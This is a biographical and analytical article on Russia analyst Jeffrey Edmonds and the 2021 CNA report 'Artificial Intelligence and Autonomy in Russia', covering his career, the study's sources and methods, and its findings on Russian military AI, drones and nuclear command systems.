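# Jeffrey Edmonds: career and work on Russian military AI

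## Edmonds's career in the Army, the CIA, the White House and the Pentagon

Jeffrey Edmonds is an American analyst of the Russian military. He works at CNA, a research organisation in Arlington, Virginia, and previously covered Russia for the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the White House. In military AI he is known mainly as the first-named author of "Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in Russia", an eight-author study that CNA produced for the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) and published in May 2021. He came to the subject as a Russia specialist, and none of his published biographies lists technical work on AI.

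Most public information about his career comes from short biographies on the websites of think tanks and conference organisers. Several share whole paragraphs word for word, presumably because Edmonds supplied the text, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are accurate. The biographies give almost no dates. The fullest current version is *Jeffrey Edmonds*, his profile page at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank where he is an adjunct senior fellow.

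### From West Point to the White House

Edmonds has a bachelor's degree from the United States Military Academy at West Point, a master's in religious studies from Boston University and a master's in public administration from Harvard's Kennedy School. He served in the Army on active duty and in the reserves, with tours in Iraq and Afghanistan. CNAS says he served for 28 years. Older biographies, including IDGA's *Jeffrey Edmonds*, a speaker's page for a January 2020 defence conference, give 22 years, probably because the biographies were written at different times. Both figures would fit a start in the second half of the 1990s, but no biography gives the year he graduated or the years of his tours.

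Edmonds was a military analyst at the CIA, though again no biography gives the years. According to the older biography, which the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, also carries, he covered "Eurasian militaries". According to the CNAS version, he was a "senior military analyst" whose portfolios ranged from insurgencies in South Asia to Eurasian security. The two accounts are compatible, and the later one may be more complete.

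From the CIA, Edmonds went to the staff of the National Security Council as Director for Russia. He was on secondment from the agency during the Obama administration, according to the author's note to his August 2020 War on the Rocks article, *Russia and China Playing Musical Chairs in Zero Gravity*. Such moves are common. Nate Reynolds, another former Director for Russia, had been the State Department's senior intelligence officer for the country, according to his Carnegie Endowment profile.

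The President discusses foreign and defence policy with senior cabinet members in the National Security Council. Its staff works in regional and subject directorates, each led by a senior director, with directors below them who each handle a single country or issue. Directors draft briefing papers for the President and the national security adviser, and bring together officials from the State Department, the Pentagon, the Treasury and the intelligence agencies to work out a common position. They do not command those agencies, and they rank at least two levels below the national security adviser. An announcement in the archive of The American Presidency Project shows that the Trump administration added another level in 2017 by naming a deputy assistant to the President to oversee the regional senior directors. According to IDGA, Edmonds advised "the president and his senior staff" on the crises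 in Ukraine and Syria, the Russian military and Russian information operations. There is no record of how often he did so in person.

His biographies give most prominence to a review of US policy toward Russia. He was its "lead director", and it ended in "a presidentially approved strategy that had global impact". The little public information about its substance comes from a research proposal he wrote for the Wilson Center. He wrote that the Obama administration had acknowledged "a deep and abiding adversarial relationship" with Russia and had developed a strategy through the interagency process, which the President approved in 2015. In his view, the strategy gave the agencies a needed push to adjust, but much work remained to understand what drives the two countries' relationship. The biographies do not date the review, but it almost certainly produced this strategy, which would put Edmonds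 on the staff by 2015 at the latest. None of them describes what the strategy contained or gives an example of its "global impact", so an outsider cannot judge that claim.

His superior for most of this time was Celeste Wallander, who was senior director for Russia and Central Asia from 2013 to 2017, according to Frontline's *Celeste Wallander*. She made some of the administration's case in public, telling a CNAS conference in June 2015 that the Russian leadership had "spun a tale" about the United States (*Remarks by Celeste Wallander, Special Assistant to the President*).

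Edmonds took over Wallander's duties during the change of administration in 2017. The older biographies give his title as "acting Senior Director for Russia", while CNAS omits "acting". The older title is better because he held the role only briefly. Brookings (2017) announced on 4 April that its scholar Fiona Hill had joined the staff as senior director for European and Russian affairs. If Edmonds took charge around the inauguration on 20 January, he held the role for about ten weeks at most.

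### CNA and the Pentagon

CNA runs the Center for Naval Analyses, a federally funded research and development centre that serves the US Navy and other defence agencies. Private organisations own such centres, but the government funds them under long-term contracts. Under procurement rules, they get more access to government information than ordinary contractors and are expected in return to be objective and free of conflicts of interest. The sponsor chooses the question and pays for the study, but the centre is responsible for its conclusions. For example, US European Command sponsored *Russian Strategy for Escalation Management* (2020), by Kofman, Fink and Edmonds, but the cover page describes the report as "the best opinion of CNA at the time of issue", which the sponsor may not share. Such a report is therefore CNA's work as well as its authors', whereas articles that CNA analysts publish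 elsewhere express only their own views.

No biography gives the year Edmonds joined CNA, but he was there by February 2019, when he signed an article as a CNA analyst. He belonged to its Russia Studies Program, which studies the Russian military, its technology and its decision-making. He has held the titles of research scientist and senior research scientist, and is now a senior analyst. In April 2022 he wrote about the invasion of Ukraine in *Start with the Political*.

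Edmonds later returned to government as senior adviser to the Assistant Secretary of Defense for International Security Affairs. According to CNAS, his portfolio covered Russia and the war in Ukraine, Europe, NATO, the Middle East and Africa. CNAS does not date the post, but his media appearances suggest when he held it. CNAS's *From Soledar to Weapons from the UK* (2023), the listing for a January radio interview, describes him as a CNA research scientist and CNAS fellow and mentions no earlier government post except the one at the White House. Tucker, in *Russian Nuclear Doctrine Change Does Not Indicate Imminent Attack, Pentagon Says* (2024), quoted him as a CNAS fellow that November, and CNAS's *Witkoff, Kushner Discuss Ukraine Peace Plans with Putin* (2025) records that he appeared on CNN in the same capacity in December 2025. Serving officials rarely comment on the news as think-tank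 fellows, so he probably held the post either between January 2023 and November 2024 or between November 2024 and December 2025. Both periods fall after the 2021 report, which he wrote as an outside analyst with White House experience.

He also founded True North Policy, which CNAS describes as a "boutique geopolitical consulting firm"; its founding date is not public either. His guest page at the radio station KCRW lists him as a fellow at the Wilson Center, and the Rainey Center's page on him lists him as a senior adviser on national security.

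### His view of Russia before the AI study

By the time the 2021 report appeared, Edmonds had been writing publicly about Russian forces for about four years, often with colleagues. In August 2017 he and Michael Kofman, another Russian military specialist at CNA, published *Why the Russian Navy Is a More Capable Adversary Than It Appears* in The National Interest. They complained that analysts portray the Russian military either as a giant or as a force about to disappear. They argued that Russia was building a navy to counter the American one, with no serious plan to compete with it ship for ship. Small, cheap corvettes would typically carry eight launch cells for long-range missiles and could fire them from just outside port. With these corvettes, submarines, mines and coastal batteries in place, the US Navy would risk losses if it came close.

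Kofman and Edmonds acknowledged the Russian navy's weaknesses. Its newer frigates had depended on gas turbines from Ukraine, and losing that supply in 2014 delayed the shipbuilding programme by about five years. The navy also kept ordering too many classes of ship with too few ships in each. In The National Interest, they called the result "a mess, but one that is slowly being cleaned up". They advised readers to be sceptical of official Russian statements, such as the naval doctrine's ambition to remain the world's second naval power, and to look instead at strategy and procurement.

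Edmonds was the sole author of the August 2020 article on space, so it is better evidence of his own thinking. Russia and China had a reason to cooperate against US space systems because both feared that American satellites would improve US missile defence and long-range strikes enough to make their nuclear deterrents vulnerable. Yet Edmonds found little direct military cooperation in space, which he attributed to mistrust and unequal economic strength. His main example was a possible exchange of Russian rocket technology for Chinese microelectronics. Western sanctions had left Russia short of advanced electronics suitable for use in space, and China had trouble with its heavy rockets. The exchange had still not happened, partly because Russia feared that China would copy the engines. In War on the Rocks he asked American planners not to "overinflate the threat" while preparing for the areas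 where cooperation might produce something new.

The escalation study is the most substantial of these works and the closest in method to what followed. Its title page lists Kofman, Anya Fink and Edmonds as authors and four colleagues as contributors. CNA published a companion guide to the Russian debates at the same time. A colleague's note, PONARS Eurasia's *New CNA Reports on Russia's Strategy for Escalation Management*, attributes both volumes to all three authors, but CNA credits the companion only to Fink and Kofman (2020).

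For the main study, the team collected more than 700 Russian-language articles on deterrence and nuclear questions, published since 1991, mostly in military journals. This is open-source analysis, meaning it uses only public material. Kofman and colleagues used the articles to reconstruct how Russian officers think a war can be kept from growing. In the officers' view, Russia begins with demonstrations, such as deploying forces or raising their readiness. If these fail, it inflicts limited damage in doses, with conventional weapons at first and possibly nuclear ones later. Each dose should convince the opponent that it would lose more than it could gain by continuing. Full retaliation comes last. The approach emphasizes making an attack painful for the enemy more than making it fail.

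The paper contrasted this with "escalate to de-escalate", a popular Western label for the idea that Russia would use a nuclear weapon early to shock its opponent into stopping. It called the label simplistic and traced the idea to Russian debates of the late 1990s and mid-2000s. It also acknowledged the limits of its evidence, since military journals show which options officers have thought through but not which one the political leadership would pick, or how far it would trust the plans. Similarly, what officers write about a new weapon does not show what their units can do with it.

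Edmonds's February 2019 article with Samuel Bendett, *Russian Battlefield Awareness and Information Dominance*, leads most directly to the AI work. Bendett is a member of the Russia Studies Program who specialises in Russian military robotics and AI. They argued that Russia was pursuing information dominance, which means seeing and using battlefield information faster than the adversary while preventing the adversary from doing the same. The Russian army had long been "a brawler" that needed contact with its opponent before it could fight. Since the 2008 war with Georgia, it had acquired more satellites, more than 2,100 drones and strong electronic warfare units, which jam and intercept signals. It was also fielding automated control systems (ACS), the Russian term for systems that collect, process and pass on information for commanding troops and weapons. One of them, Sozvezdie, was to link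 units from division down to platoon through some eleven subsystems.

The article gives a more confident account of Russian progress than the piece on the navy, and it relies more on official Russian figures. Its count of 23,000 drone sorties and 140,000 flight hours in Syria, for example, comes from the Russian Ministry of Defence. Syria was also an easy test in some respects, since the rebels had no air force. Edmonds and Bendett nonetheless concluded that the new capabilities would pose "a significant challenge" to US forces in any future conflict. AI takes up two sentences of the article. They wrote that Russia was keen to use it in the contest over information, and cited Yury Borisov, then a deputy defence minister, who had said in March 2018 that Russia would need it to win cyber wars.

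## How Russian military AI became part of his work at CNA

By the summer of 2020, CNA had begun a yearlong study of Russian AI because the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) wanted to know what Russia was doing in the field. National Defense magazine reported in July 2021 that the JAIC had been working since 2018 to help the whole Defense Department adopt AI. The JAIC's director, Lieutenant General Michael Groen, told the magazine that the Russian military wanted to lead in turning AI into weapons.

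Accounts of the JAIC's part in the study differ slightly. National Defense wrote that the JAIC commissioned the report. The JAIC funded it, according to the Information Professionals Association's notes to *#48 Bendett and Edmonds on AI and Autonomy in Russia*, a podcast on which the two men discussed their findings. On its project page, *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in Russia*, CNA wrote only that the researchers "worked closely with" the office. All three accounts can be true. The report carries a federal contract number from 2016, two years before the JAIC began work, so the money probably went through a contract that CNA already held.

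Some Russian military authors had cited a 2019 American article that called for an automated system of nuclear retaliation. In *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in Russia*, Edmonds, Bendett and colleagues (2021) pointed out that Lieutenant General Shanahan had publicly rejected the idea while he was director of the JAIC. The correction is fair, but the JAIC, which Shanahan had headed, sponsored the study.

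The JAIC lasted about a year after the report. The Department of Defense memorandum *Initial Operating Capability of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* created a senior post for data and AI from 1 February 2022. The officer's organisation absorbed the JAIC, the Defense Digital Service, the chief data officer and the data platform Advana. It became fully operational on 1 June, according to Defense News' *Pentagon's AI, data office fully operational as leadership posts filled* (2022).

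At CNA, the study went to the Russia Studies Program. The programme suited the project, which covered who was developing AI in Russia, who funded it and for what purpose, because the answers lay mostly in Russian documents. Russian uncrewed systems and AI were already among the programme's core subjects, according to an archived version of CNA's *Russia Studies Program* page. The podcast notes list Edmonds's fields at the time as the Russian military, foreign policy, threat perceptions, and information and cyber operations. His publications listed on the archived page, from 2019 and 2020, deal with NATO, US-Russian relations and space.

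The report names no project leader. Its author list starts with Edmonds, Bendett and Anya Fink, out of alphabetical order, and the other five follow alphabetically. The same three are the contacts on the current version of the project page, CNA's *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in Russia*. They probably did the most to shape the study, with Edmonds in charge.

### The newsletter

The team began with a CNA newsletter, *Artificial Intelligence in Russia*, which came out about every two weeks. Issue 5 appeared on 1 July 2020, so the first issue probably dates from early May. Issue 22, the last before the report, appeared on 12 March 2021. The series then paused for almost seven months and resumed in October as *AI and Autonomy in Russia*. It reached at least Issue 30, which CNA lists on its current *Russia Studies Program* page.

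The covers credit the programme as a whole, but the official documentation form for Issue 11 of *Artificial Intelligence in Russia* also lists Fink (2020) in brackets. She may have compiled that issue or just been responsible for it.

Issue 23 of CNA's *AI and Autonomy in Russia* appeared on 8 October 2021, five months too late to contribute to the report, but it is a good example of the raw material. It has 19 short items under five headings: two on government and law, four on the military and security, five on companies, three on education and five on international collaboration. Each item summarises a development in a paragraph or more and lists its sources, most of them Russian. The issue ends with a longer "spotlight" on a single system.

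The team was studying the whole Russian AI sector, on which the armed forces would draw for specialists and technology, so much of the material it collected has no direct connection with weapons. For example, the mobile operator MTS had announced a $100 million fund for AI start-ups and put the first $10 million into a chip maker in San Diego. Moscow State University was making a basic AI course compulsory for all full-time students, and about 500 schools had begun teaching the subject in a pilot programme.

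Even the four military and security items contain little about military AI. Two are about Roscosmos, the state space agency. The other two are about a new five-year course for officers who will command drone units, and a Rocket Forces patent for a drone that measures radioactive and chemical contamination. The officer course is probably the most informative item, since an army that trains career officers for drone units evidently expects to have many of them. But the course was still a trial at a single school, and the item's only source is one article in the newspaper Izvestia.

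The analysts added brief judgements. When the head of Roscosmos promised that Russia's future space station would feature AI, they noted that he had not explained how. Roscosmos also planned to spend about $7,500 studying the use of robots to guard its facilities, and they inferred from the sum that this was only an exploratory step. The newsletter lists the same sources for both items, and none of their titles is about guarding facilities, so someone probably copied the list by mistake. Such a slip is unsurprising in a newsletter published every two weeks, but it matters more when other work cites the newsletter.

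The spotlight covers Sarma, an underwater vehicle under development at the Advanced Research Foundation, a Russian counterpart to the Pentagon's DARPA. The developers expected it to travel 8,000 kilometres and stay underwater for three months. Because its depth limit was 1,000 metres, the analysts reasoned that it would suit waters closer to shore, such as the Northern Sea Route along Russia's Arctic coast. They described its propulsion, possible missions and funding problems, but not the software that would let it navigate on its own.

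### From newsletters to a report

From the newsletters, the team learned which organisations kept appearing and where it needed to do more research. The team also used some newsletter material directly in the report. For example, Edmonds and colleagues wrote that smaller Russian firms feared government funding would favour state-owned and large companies, and cited Issue 7 of their newsletter. Readers have to look in that issue for the original Russian source.

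For the fuller study, the team collected Russian laws and other legal documents, official statements, manufacturers' product information, military journals, conference proceedings and individual publications. The government chapter drew on the many official documents available, while the military chapter relied more on Russian news reports. These reports are weaker evidence than the military journals used in the 2020 escalation study, because a news story about a weapon often repeats what the manufacturer or the ministry told the reporter.

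The team then mapped the organisations, sorting them into government bodies, state-owned companies, the military, universities and private firms, and traced the money and joint projects that connected them. For example, the report's diagram for Marker, an experimental ground robot, places the Advanced Research Foundation at the centre, with Southern Federal University and five other organisations around it. Appendices list AI-related laws, conferences, defence organisations and military systems. This kind of map shows who works with whom, which public sources can establish fairly well.

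Edmonds and his colleagues deliberately "cast a wide net" when listing military systems. They included any system that their sources associated with AI or autonomy, even if a news report mentioned only "AI components" and gave no details. Several entries have no name, and a few have no known manufacturer. The list includes the nuclear-armed underwater vehicle Poseidon, although the Russian government has not disclosed how autonomous it is. It also includes a self-driving Kamaz truck because the team considered its military uses obvious, although the online sources on it mentioned none. This approach makes sense for a survey meant to be comprehensive, but it also means that the length of the list partly reflects how freely Russian officials and companies use the term AI.

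The profiles of individual systems after the list, taken from the team's newsletters, are more careful. One describes the POM-3 landmine, whose developer said it could tell a soldier from a farmer by the vibrations of their steps. The authors wrote that mines had long used such signatures, that AI's role was unclear, and that they did not know what assumptions the mine would have to make. The profile of Bylina, an electronic warfare system, rests on Izvestia and two Russian military websites and repeatedly qualifies the system's abilities with "purportedly".

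The team consulted CNA's Center for Autonomy and Artificial Intelligence on technical questions, and the centre helped it understand the significance of some of the Russian reports. Bendett belonged to both the team and the centre, so the centre's advice was not entirely independent. Edmonds and colleagues did not say which claims the centre advised on.

The authors stated the report's main limits on the first page. They warned that many of the people who speak and write about AI in Russia do not necessarily understand the field, and said that the report's emphasis was not on technical review. The first limit matters most for the military chapter. When a general predicts that machines will soon make decisions on their own, he may be describing a real programme, repeating something he has read or arguing for a budget. The report's method can establish that he made the prediction, but usually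 not why.

On its project page, CNA calls the report "the first major piece of US research" on Russia's main AI initiatives and achievements. The claim is reasonable if it refers to breadth, since the 256-page report covers law, education, business and diplomacy as well as the military. But the report cites an earlier American study of Russian AI, an October 2020 paper in which Margarita Konaev and James Dunham of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology counted and classified Russian AI publications from 2010 to 2018.

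### The co-authors

Samuel Bendett brought the most experience with the subject. An early GovExec biography, *Samuel Bendett*, links to his December 2017 article on Russia's uncrewed military systems. He had previously worked on emerging technologies at the National Defense University, and he is a native Russian speaker. The podcast notes describe Edmonds as having a "working knowledge" of Russian, so he must have depended to some extent on colleagues in a study that relied on Russian texts.

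*In AI, Russia Is Hustling To Catch Up* (Bendett, 2018) had already covered some of the same topics as the 2021 report. Bendett estimated that Russia was investing about 700 million rubles ($12.5 million) a year in AI, compared with billions in the United States and China. He concluded that Western militaries had no immediate cause for alarm, except perhaps in electronic warfare. His examples included Bylina, the Su-35 fighter and the underwater vehicle Galtel, all of which the 2021 report profiles.

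Three weeks before the report came out, Bendett presented slides titled *Russian Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research, Development, Test & Evaluation (RDT&E)* (2021). They defined "digitization" and "intellectualization", two terms that Russian officers use for bringing computing and AI into the armed forces. The report's military chapter uses nearly the same wording. That does not show that he wrote the chapter, since the chapters are unsigned and the team shared its material. In August 2026, Bendett was still at CNA, as an adviser, and was also an adjunct senior fellow at CNAS (CNAS, *Bendett & Rumer on Tenuous Nature of Russia-Ukraine Conflict*, 2026).

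Michael Kofman contributed most clearly to the opening chapter, where a note credits *Russia's State Capacity in 2030*, an August 2020 CNA paper by Kofman and others, as a source for parts of the text. The chapter is meant for readers who know AI better than they know Russia, and deals mainly with the country's military, economy, technology and population. It describes Russia as a great power that is weak compared with the United States and China, but not in absolute terms. In 2017, Kofman and Edmonds had taken a similar middle position on the Russian navy.

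Kofman was directing the Russia Studies Program by October 2021, when he approved Issue 23 of the newsletter. Ken Gause, who headed CNA's Adversary Analytics Program, had approved the report in May. Kofman left CNA for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in 2023 and is a senior fellow there, according to its page *Michael Kofman*.

The other five authors had backgrounds further from military AI. Anya Fink studies Russian strategy, deterrence and nuclear weapons, and had held fellowships at the RAND Corporation and in the US Senate, according to European Leadership Network's *Dr Anya Loukianova Fink*. The programme's archived publication list includes work by Dmitry Gorenburg on Russia's political elite and its military ties with China, Kasey Stricklin on disinformation, Mary Chesnut on women in the Russian military, and Julian Waller on politics and parliament in Belarus. This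 range suited a report with chapters on law, education and foreign partnerships, but Bendett was the only author with a record of specialising in military technology.

For most of the eight researchers who wrote about Russian military AI, the subject was one assignment among several. All of them except Edmonds and Bendett also contributed to *Russian Approaches to Competition* (Kofman, Gorenburg and colleagues, 2021), a study of Russian strategy that CNA published in October 2021.

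## What Edmonds and his co-authors argued about Russian military AI

In 2021, Edmonds and colleagues expected Russia to remain a follower in AI research but thought it could become a leader in using AI in war. They argued that Russian science and industry were in no position to produce breakthroughs but could stay close behind the leading countries and benefit from their advances. They compared AI with the internet, which Russia had become a leader in using as a weapon despite playing little part in the basic research behind it.

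Their best support for this position is a quoted interview with Sergey Levine, a Russian-born AI researcher at Berkeley. Levine doubted that a laboratory outside the open scientific community could make a major breakthrough, because nearly every result builds closely on earlier ones. He also said that the best Russian papers now appear in English. If he was right, Russia was unlikely to develop a major advance in secret, but its engineers could read about most advances made elsewhere.

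The internet comparison is weaker support. Edmonds and his colleagues credited it to Gregory Allen, then the JAIC's chief of strategy and communications. Groen, the JAIC's director, used it too in Yasmin Tadjdeh's July 2021 *Algorithmic Warfare* column in *National Defense*, so he was repeating an idea from his own office. Also, a cyberattack needs little more than skilled people and ordinary computers, whereas combat robots and command networks need chips, radios and factories.

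### Information dominance and the automated control system

Edmonds and his co-authors traced the Russian interest in AI to the Soviet military's difficulty "seeing" the battlefield, despite the enormous firepower it could bring to a battle. The problem persisted after the Cold War, and Russian reconnaissance performed poorly in the 2008 war with Georgia.

Russian officers studied American operations in Yugoslavia, Iraq, Afghanistan and Libya. They noticed how the US military networked its sensors, commanders and weapons. They also concluded that the United States would open a war with salvos of long-range precision weapons to cripple its opponent early. Russia had no comparable strike force, so it built dense air defences, which have to detect, sort and engage many missiles within minutes. Russian strategists hoped that AI could do the sorting faster than people.

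Information dominance also means disrupting the enemy. Russian writers on electronic warfare had long discussed how to "disorganize" an opponent's forces, and by 2021 others were applying the idea to operations in general. This part of the argument is persuasive because an army with this history would want better information whatever the technology, so the argument does not depend on what Russian officials said about AI.

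The Russian military planned to put AI mainly into its automated control system (ACS). The term covers many systems at different levels, and the defense ministry's definition does not require them to use AI. One of them, Akatsiya-M, gives operational commanders a picture of the fighting in real time. Edmonds and colleagues compared the ACS as a whole with Joint All-Domain Command and Control, the Pentagon's plan to connect the sensors of all its services.

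Their main example was a 2019 drill by Russia's Caspian Fleet. Air, land and sea forces loaded data on targets into a single shared "information space" as they detected them. The command then chose how to attack each target according to its type. The newspaper Izvestia reported that the system that analysed the data had "AI elements", but Edmonds and his co-authors did not explain what these did. An ordinary shared database with some rules for matching weapons to targets could have produced the same result.

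In June 2019, another ACS connected S-400 and Pantsir air defence systems with aircraft and Black Sea forces in Crimea to defeat a simulated attack by 70 cruise missiles. Edmonds and colleagues noted that human operators still ran the ACS. The ministry expected AI later to find targets and distribute missile strikes without them. The two drills are therefore good evidence that Russia was connecting its forces, but not that it was already using AI to command them.

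The most ambitious claim came from Sergei Shoigu, the defence minister, who said in December 2019 that Russia had a system that could predict armed conflicts. It would compare current deployments with a database of past ones, such as the numbers of ships, aircraft and missiles deployed before the bombing of Yugoslavia, and raise an alarm if they looked similar. Edmonds and his co-authors compared the system with KAIROS, a DARPA research programme. They pointed out that earlier systems of this kind had either failed to match patterns to real events or needed too much manual training. They found no explanation of how Shoigu's system learned from past conflicts, and it would have had few such wars to learn from.

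### Seven dimensions of autonomy

According to Edmonds and colleagues, the Russian military had no clear official definitions of autonomy. Its encyclopedia describes a robotic system as one that can act both on its own and with an operator, and does not distinguish between armed and unarmed machines. Under the Pentagon's narrower definitions, an autonomous weapon can select and attack targets by itself once activated, while a semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that a person has selected.

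Edmonds and his co-authors described the Russian systems using seven dimensions from a 2015 essay by Andrew Williams in a NATO volume. A machine can have several at once, and none implies that the machine may fire without permission.

| Dimension | What the machine does | Russian example |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | Has goals that drive its behaviour | Marker, carrying out a soldier's orders |
| Sensing | Takes in information about itself and its surroundings | Bylina, scanning the battlefield for electronic signals |
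| Interpreting | Turns raw data into a form it can use for decisions | The Su-35S fighter's onboard computer |
| Rationalizing | Weighs information against its condition, surroundings and goals, and generates courses of action | Galtel, mapping the sea floor and avoiding obstacles |
| Decision making | Selects a course of action | A design for semi-autonomous dredging platforms |
| Evaluating | Judges the consequences of its actions against its goals and outside limits | Software for designing and testing aircraft turbines |
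| Adapting | Changes how it works to meet its goals better | Fedor, a humanoid robot for dangerous rescue missions |

The first four examples are military, but the last three are a dredger, turbine design software and a rescue robot. The software hardly fits its category, because it helps engineers evaluate a design and does not evaluate its own actions. If these were the best examples the team could find, Russia had made little progress by 2021 on weapons with the more demanding kinds of autonomy.

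Marker illustrates how the dimensions apply to one machine. Edmonds and his colleagues correctly describe it as a ground robot in their profile but mislabel it as an underwater vehicle in their table. Its developers called it a "soldier's assistant on the battlefield". A soldier sets its goal by pointing his own weapon at a target. Marker can carry a machine gun, anti-tank missiles or grenade launchers, and was also meant to launch small drones that scout or attack. Machine vision would handle sensing and interpreting. The developers were testing autonomous navigation and neural networks (programs that learn patterns from examples) for rationalizing and decision making.

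The profile contains little on the last two dimensions. Oleg Martyanov, who led the work on the Marker test bed at the Advanced Research Foundation, described a plan for five Markers to pursue a task together and share information. He said the ultimate goal was to "teach" the robot to work independently at great distances from its operator. Edmonds and his co-authors concluded that Russia did not yet appear able to produce the fully autonomous vehicles that the foundation had in mind.

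### Drones in Syria and the count of 150 systems

Russia had far more experience with remotely operated drones. According to Defence Ministry figures that Edmonds and Bendett used in 2019, its drones had made over 23,000 flights of about six hours each in Syria by July 2018. Short- and medium-range reconnaissance drones received most of the credit. Russia had no true strike drone in Syria, so it used artillery and crewed aircraft for attacks.

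Edmonds and his co-authors expected this to change. In the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh, Azerbaijan defeated Armenian forces within weeks using ground troops, armed drones and loitering munitions, which circle over an area before diving on a target. Russia's defence ministry then called for more of both types of drone. By April 2021, Russian forces had tested the loitering munitions Kub and Lancet in Syria and operated Orion strike drones there. Okhotnik, a 20-tonne stealth drone designed to fly alongside the Su-57 fighter, was due to reach the troops from 2024. The tests show that Russia was working to close the gap, but not how soon it could mass-produce such drones.

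The report's best-known figure is its count of more than 150 systems. Groen told National Defense that Edmonds and his co-authors had identified that many "AI-enabled military systems" in various stages of development. That description is too strong, because they had deliberately included a broad range of systems. Their appendix includes the Orlan-10 and several other drones whose entries under AI and autonomy say only "Tactical ISR", meaning intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance. The shorter list in the military chapter has about 40 entries, including a system for inspecting steel. The figure is a useful measure of how widely the Russian military and its suppliers were experimenting, but not a useful count of AI weapons.

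### The debate on human control

Russian leaders disagreed in public about how much machines should do by themselves. At an AI conference in December 2020, President Putin said that AI would never replace people and that people should treat it as a "faithful assistant". Borisov had argued that people create new technologies and that these technologies will not work without people.

By contrast, Colonel-General Vladimir Zarudnitsky, head of the General Staff's academy, argued in January 2021 that greater autonomy was inevitable and that Russia had to plan for it. He wrote in Military Thought, the General Staff's journal, that the military would move from controlling robots to "setting tasks for the robot". Other officers speculated that once a single network connected all of a country's AI systems, those systems could replace people entirely at the lower levels of command. Sceptics answered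 that there was too little training data for AI to find the inventive, risky solutions a good commander might choose.

Edmonds and colleagues thought this sense of inevitability came partly from Russian beliefs about U.S. and Chinese intentions. They found that nobody had worked out how to reconcile the two positions. They wrote that it was unclear "where human control would end and where independent AI-enabled action would begin". This is among their most useful findings because it describes a gap in the debate and does not depend on whether any particular weapon worked.

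The two positions may be closer than they look, however. Vitaly Davydov, the deputy director of the Advanced Research Foundation, predicted in 2020 that robots would gradually replace soldiers but that a person would set their tasks and control them. Putin and Zarudnitsky could both agree to that prediction, which leaves open whether a person who has given a robot its orders must also approve each attack.

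At the UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons, Russian diplomats opposed binding rules on the grounds that such weapons did not exist yet and that the existing laws of war were sufficient. They also wanted states to agree on definitions first, although Russia's own military had none that separated autonomous weapons from semi-autonomous ones. Edmonds and his co-authors reported that Russia supported "meaningful human control" as a possible point of agreement, but doubted that states could settle what counted as meaningful without politicising it.

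### AI in the nuclear forces

Edmonds and his co-authors begin their account of Russian nuclear forces with a fear he had described in his 2020 article on space, that American long-range strikes and missile defences could together defeat Russia's deterrent. Better reconnaissance satellites would add to the danger by making it easier to find Russia's mobile land-based missiles, the part of its arsenal most likely to survive.

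AI could help Russia with early warning, damage assessment and planning a response in the few minutes available. But the Russian sources were cautious about giving it a larger role. In 2021, several military authors wrote in Military Thought that AI should analyse the situation while people made the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Press reports on an AI upgrade for the missile warning radars stressed that no part of the system would "think" on its own.

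Edmonds and his colleagues described how Russia's existing automated retaliation system, the Soviet-built Perimeter or "Dead Hand", is believed to work. The leadership switches it on in a crisis, and its sensors monitor for signs of a nuclear attack. If an attack has incapacitated the leaders, a human command unit checks the sensor reports against the authority it has received, and the system can then send launch orders to the surviving forces. Because Perimeter guarantees retaliation even if the leaders die, they have less reason to launch in haste on an uncertain warning.

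Edmonds and his co-authors called the system semi-automatic and inferred that Russia prefers to keep people involved. They cited a 2017 US Defense Intelligence Agency report and hedged several details. The inference is reasonable, but a Soviet design is better evidence of what Soviet planners wanted than of what their successors would build. Nothing in the description requires machine learning.

Edmonds and his co-authors also listed five of the new weapons that Putin presented in March 2018. Guidance was the only aspect of AI or autonomy they could name for all five. Poseidon, the nuclear-armed underwater vehicle, would have to cross an ocean without a crew, so it is clearly autonomous to some degree, but they could not tell whether it used machine learning. They noted that route-finding is an old technique and that crossing open water is fairly simple compared with what other robots already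 did.

The lead designer of the Avangard glide vehicle said that it calculates its path before launch and that nobody, including the Russians who fire it, knows which path it will take. This does not require machine learning, because a conventional program can also select among routes unpredictably.

### The weaknesses the authors identified

State-owned companies led Russian AI development, and the government paid for much of it. The state bank Sber drafted the national AI strategy and the roadmap, which called for 392 billion rubles by 2024. In August 2020 the government approved an AI project of about 36 billion. In December a deputy prime minister raised the figure to 86.5 billion, of which Sber was to provide 55 billion. Edmonds and his colleagues cited Russian economists who feared that subsidies would lead companies to seek more government money rather than become more efficient.

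Russia's private AI sector was small. Private investment in AI was $172.5 million in 2019, and Russian researchers counted 198 start-ups. Yandex, the country's leading internet company, had less influence on AI policy than Sber, partly because the government distrusted private ownership.

Specialists were also leaving. Russian software developers earned about a quarter as much as their American counterparts, and half of defence enterprises were short of staff in 2016. Sber's chief executive said Russia had 6,000 to 6,500 AI developers. In 2020, business representatives warned the prime minister that another 10,000 to 15,000 IT specialists might leave by the end of 2021.

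Russia also depended on American, Taiwanese and South Korean chips to run AI. This limits one of the report's arguments for Russian strength. The opening chapter estimated Russian military spending at $150–180 billion a year after adjusting for lower prices in Russia, compared with about $60 billion at market exchange rates. The adjustment works only for things Russia makes at home, as the authors acknowledged, and Russia pays at least as much as other buyers for imported chips.

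Edmonds and his co-authors also found that Russia was good at research and prototypes but poor at mass production, often because a single supplier failed to deliver an essential component. The government expected civilian advances to reach the armed forces, but they found little direct cooperation between the civilian sector and the military, and did not know whether private companies would join military research at all. These weaknesses bear directly on the report's central claim, because a country can follow the leaders in AI only if it can turn what it learns into equipment for its troops. They give more reason to doubt that Russia can do this than the report's comparison with the internet suggests.

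### What Edmonds said in his own name

CNA released the report on 24 May 2021, according to O'Connor's Newsweek article *Russia Is Building an Army of Robot Weapons* (2021). Edmonds and Bendett then spoke to the defence press. The fullest account of Edmonds's views is Eversden's *A warning to DoD* (2021), written for C4ISRNET and also carried by its sister title Air Force Times. It opens with the claim, in Eversden's words rather than Edmonds's, that the Russian military was more advanced than the United States had realised.

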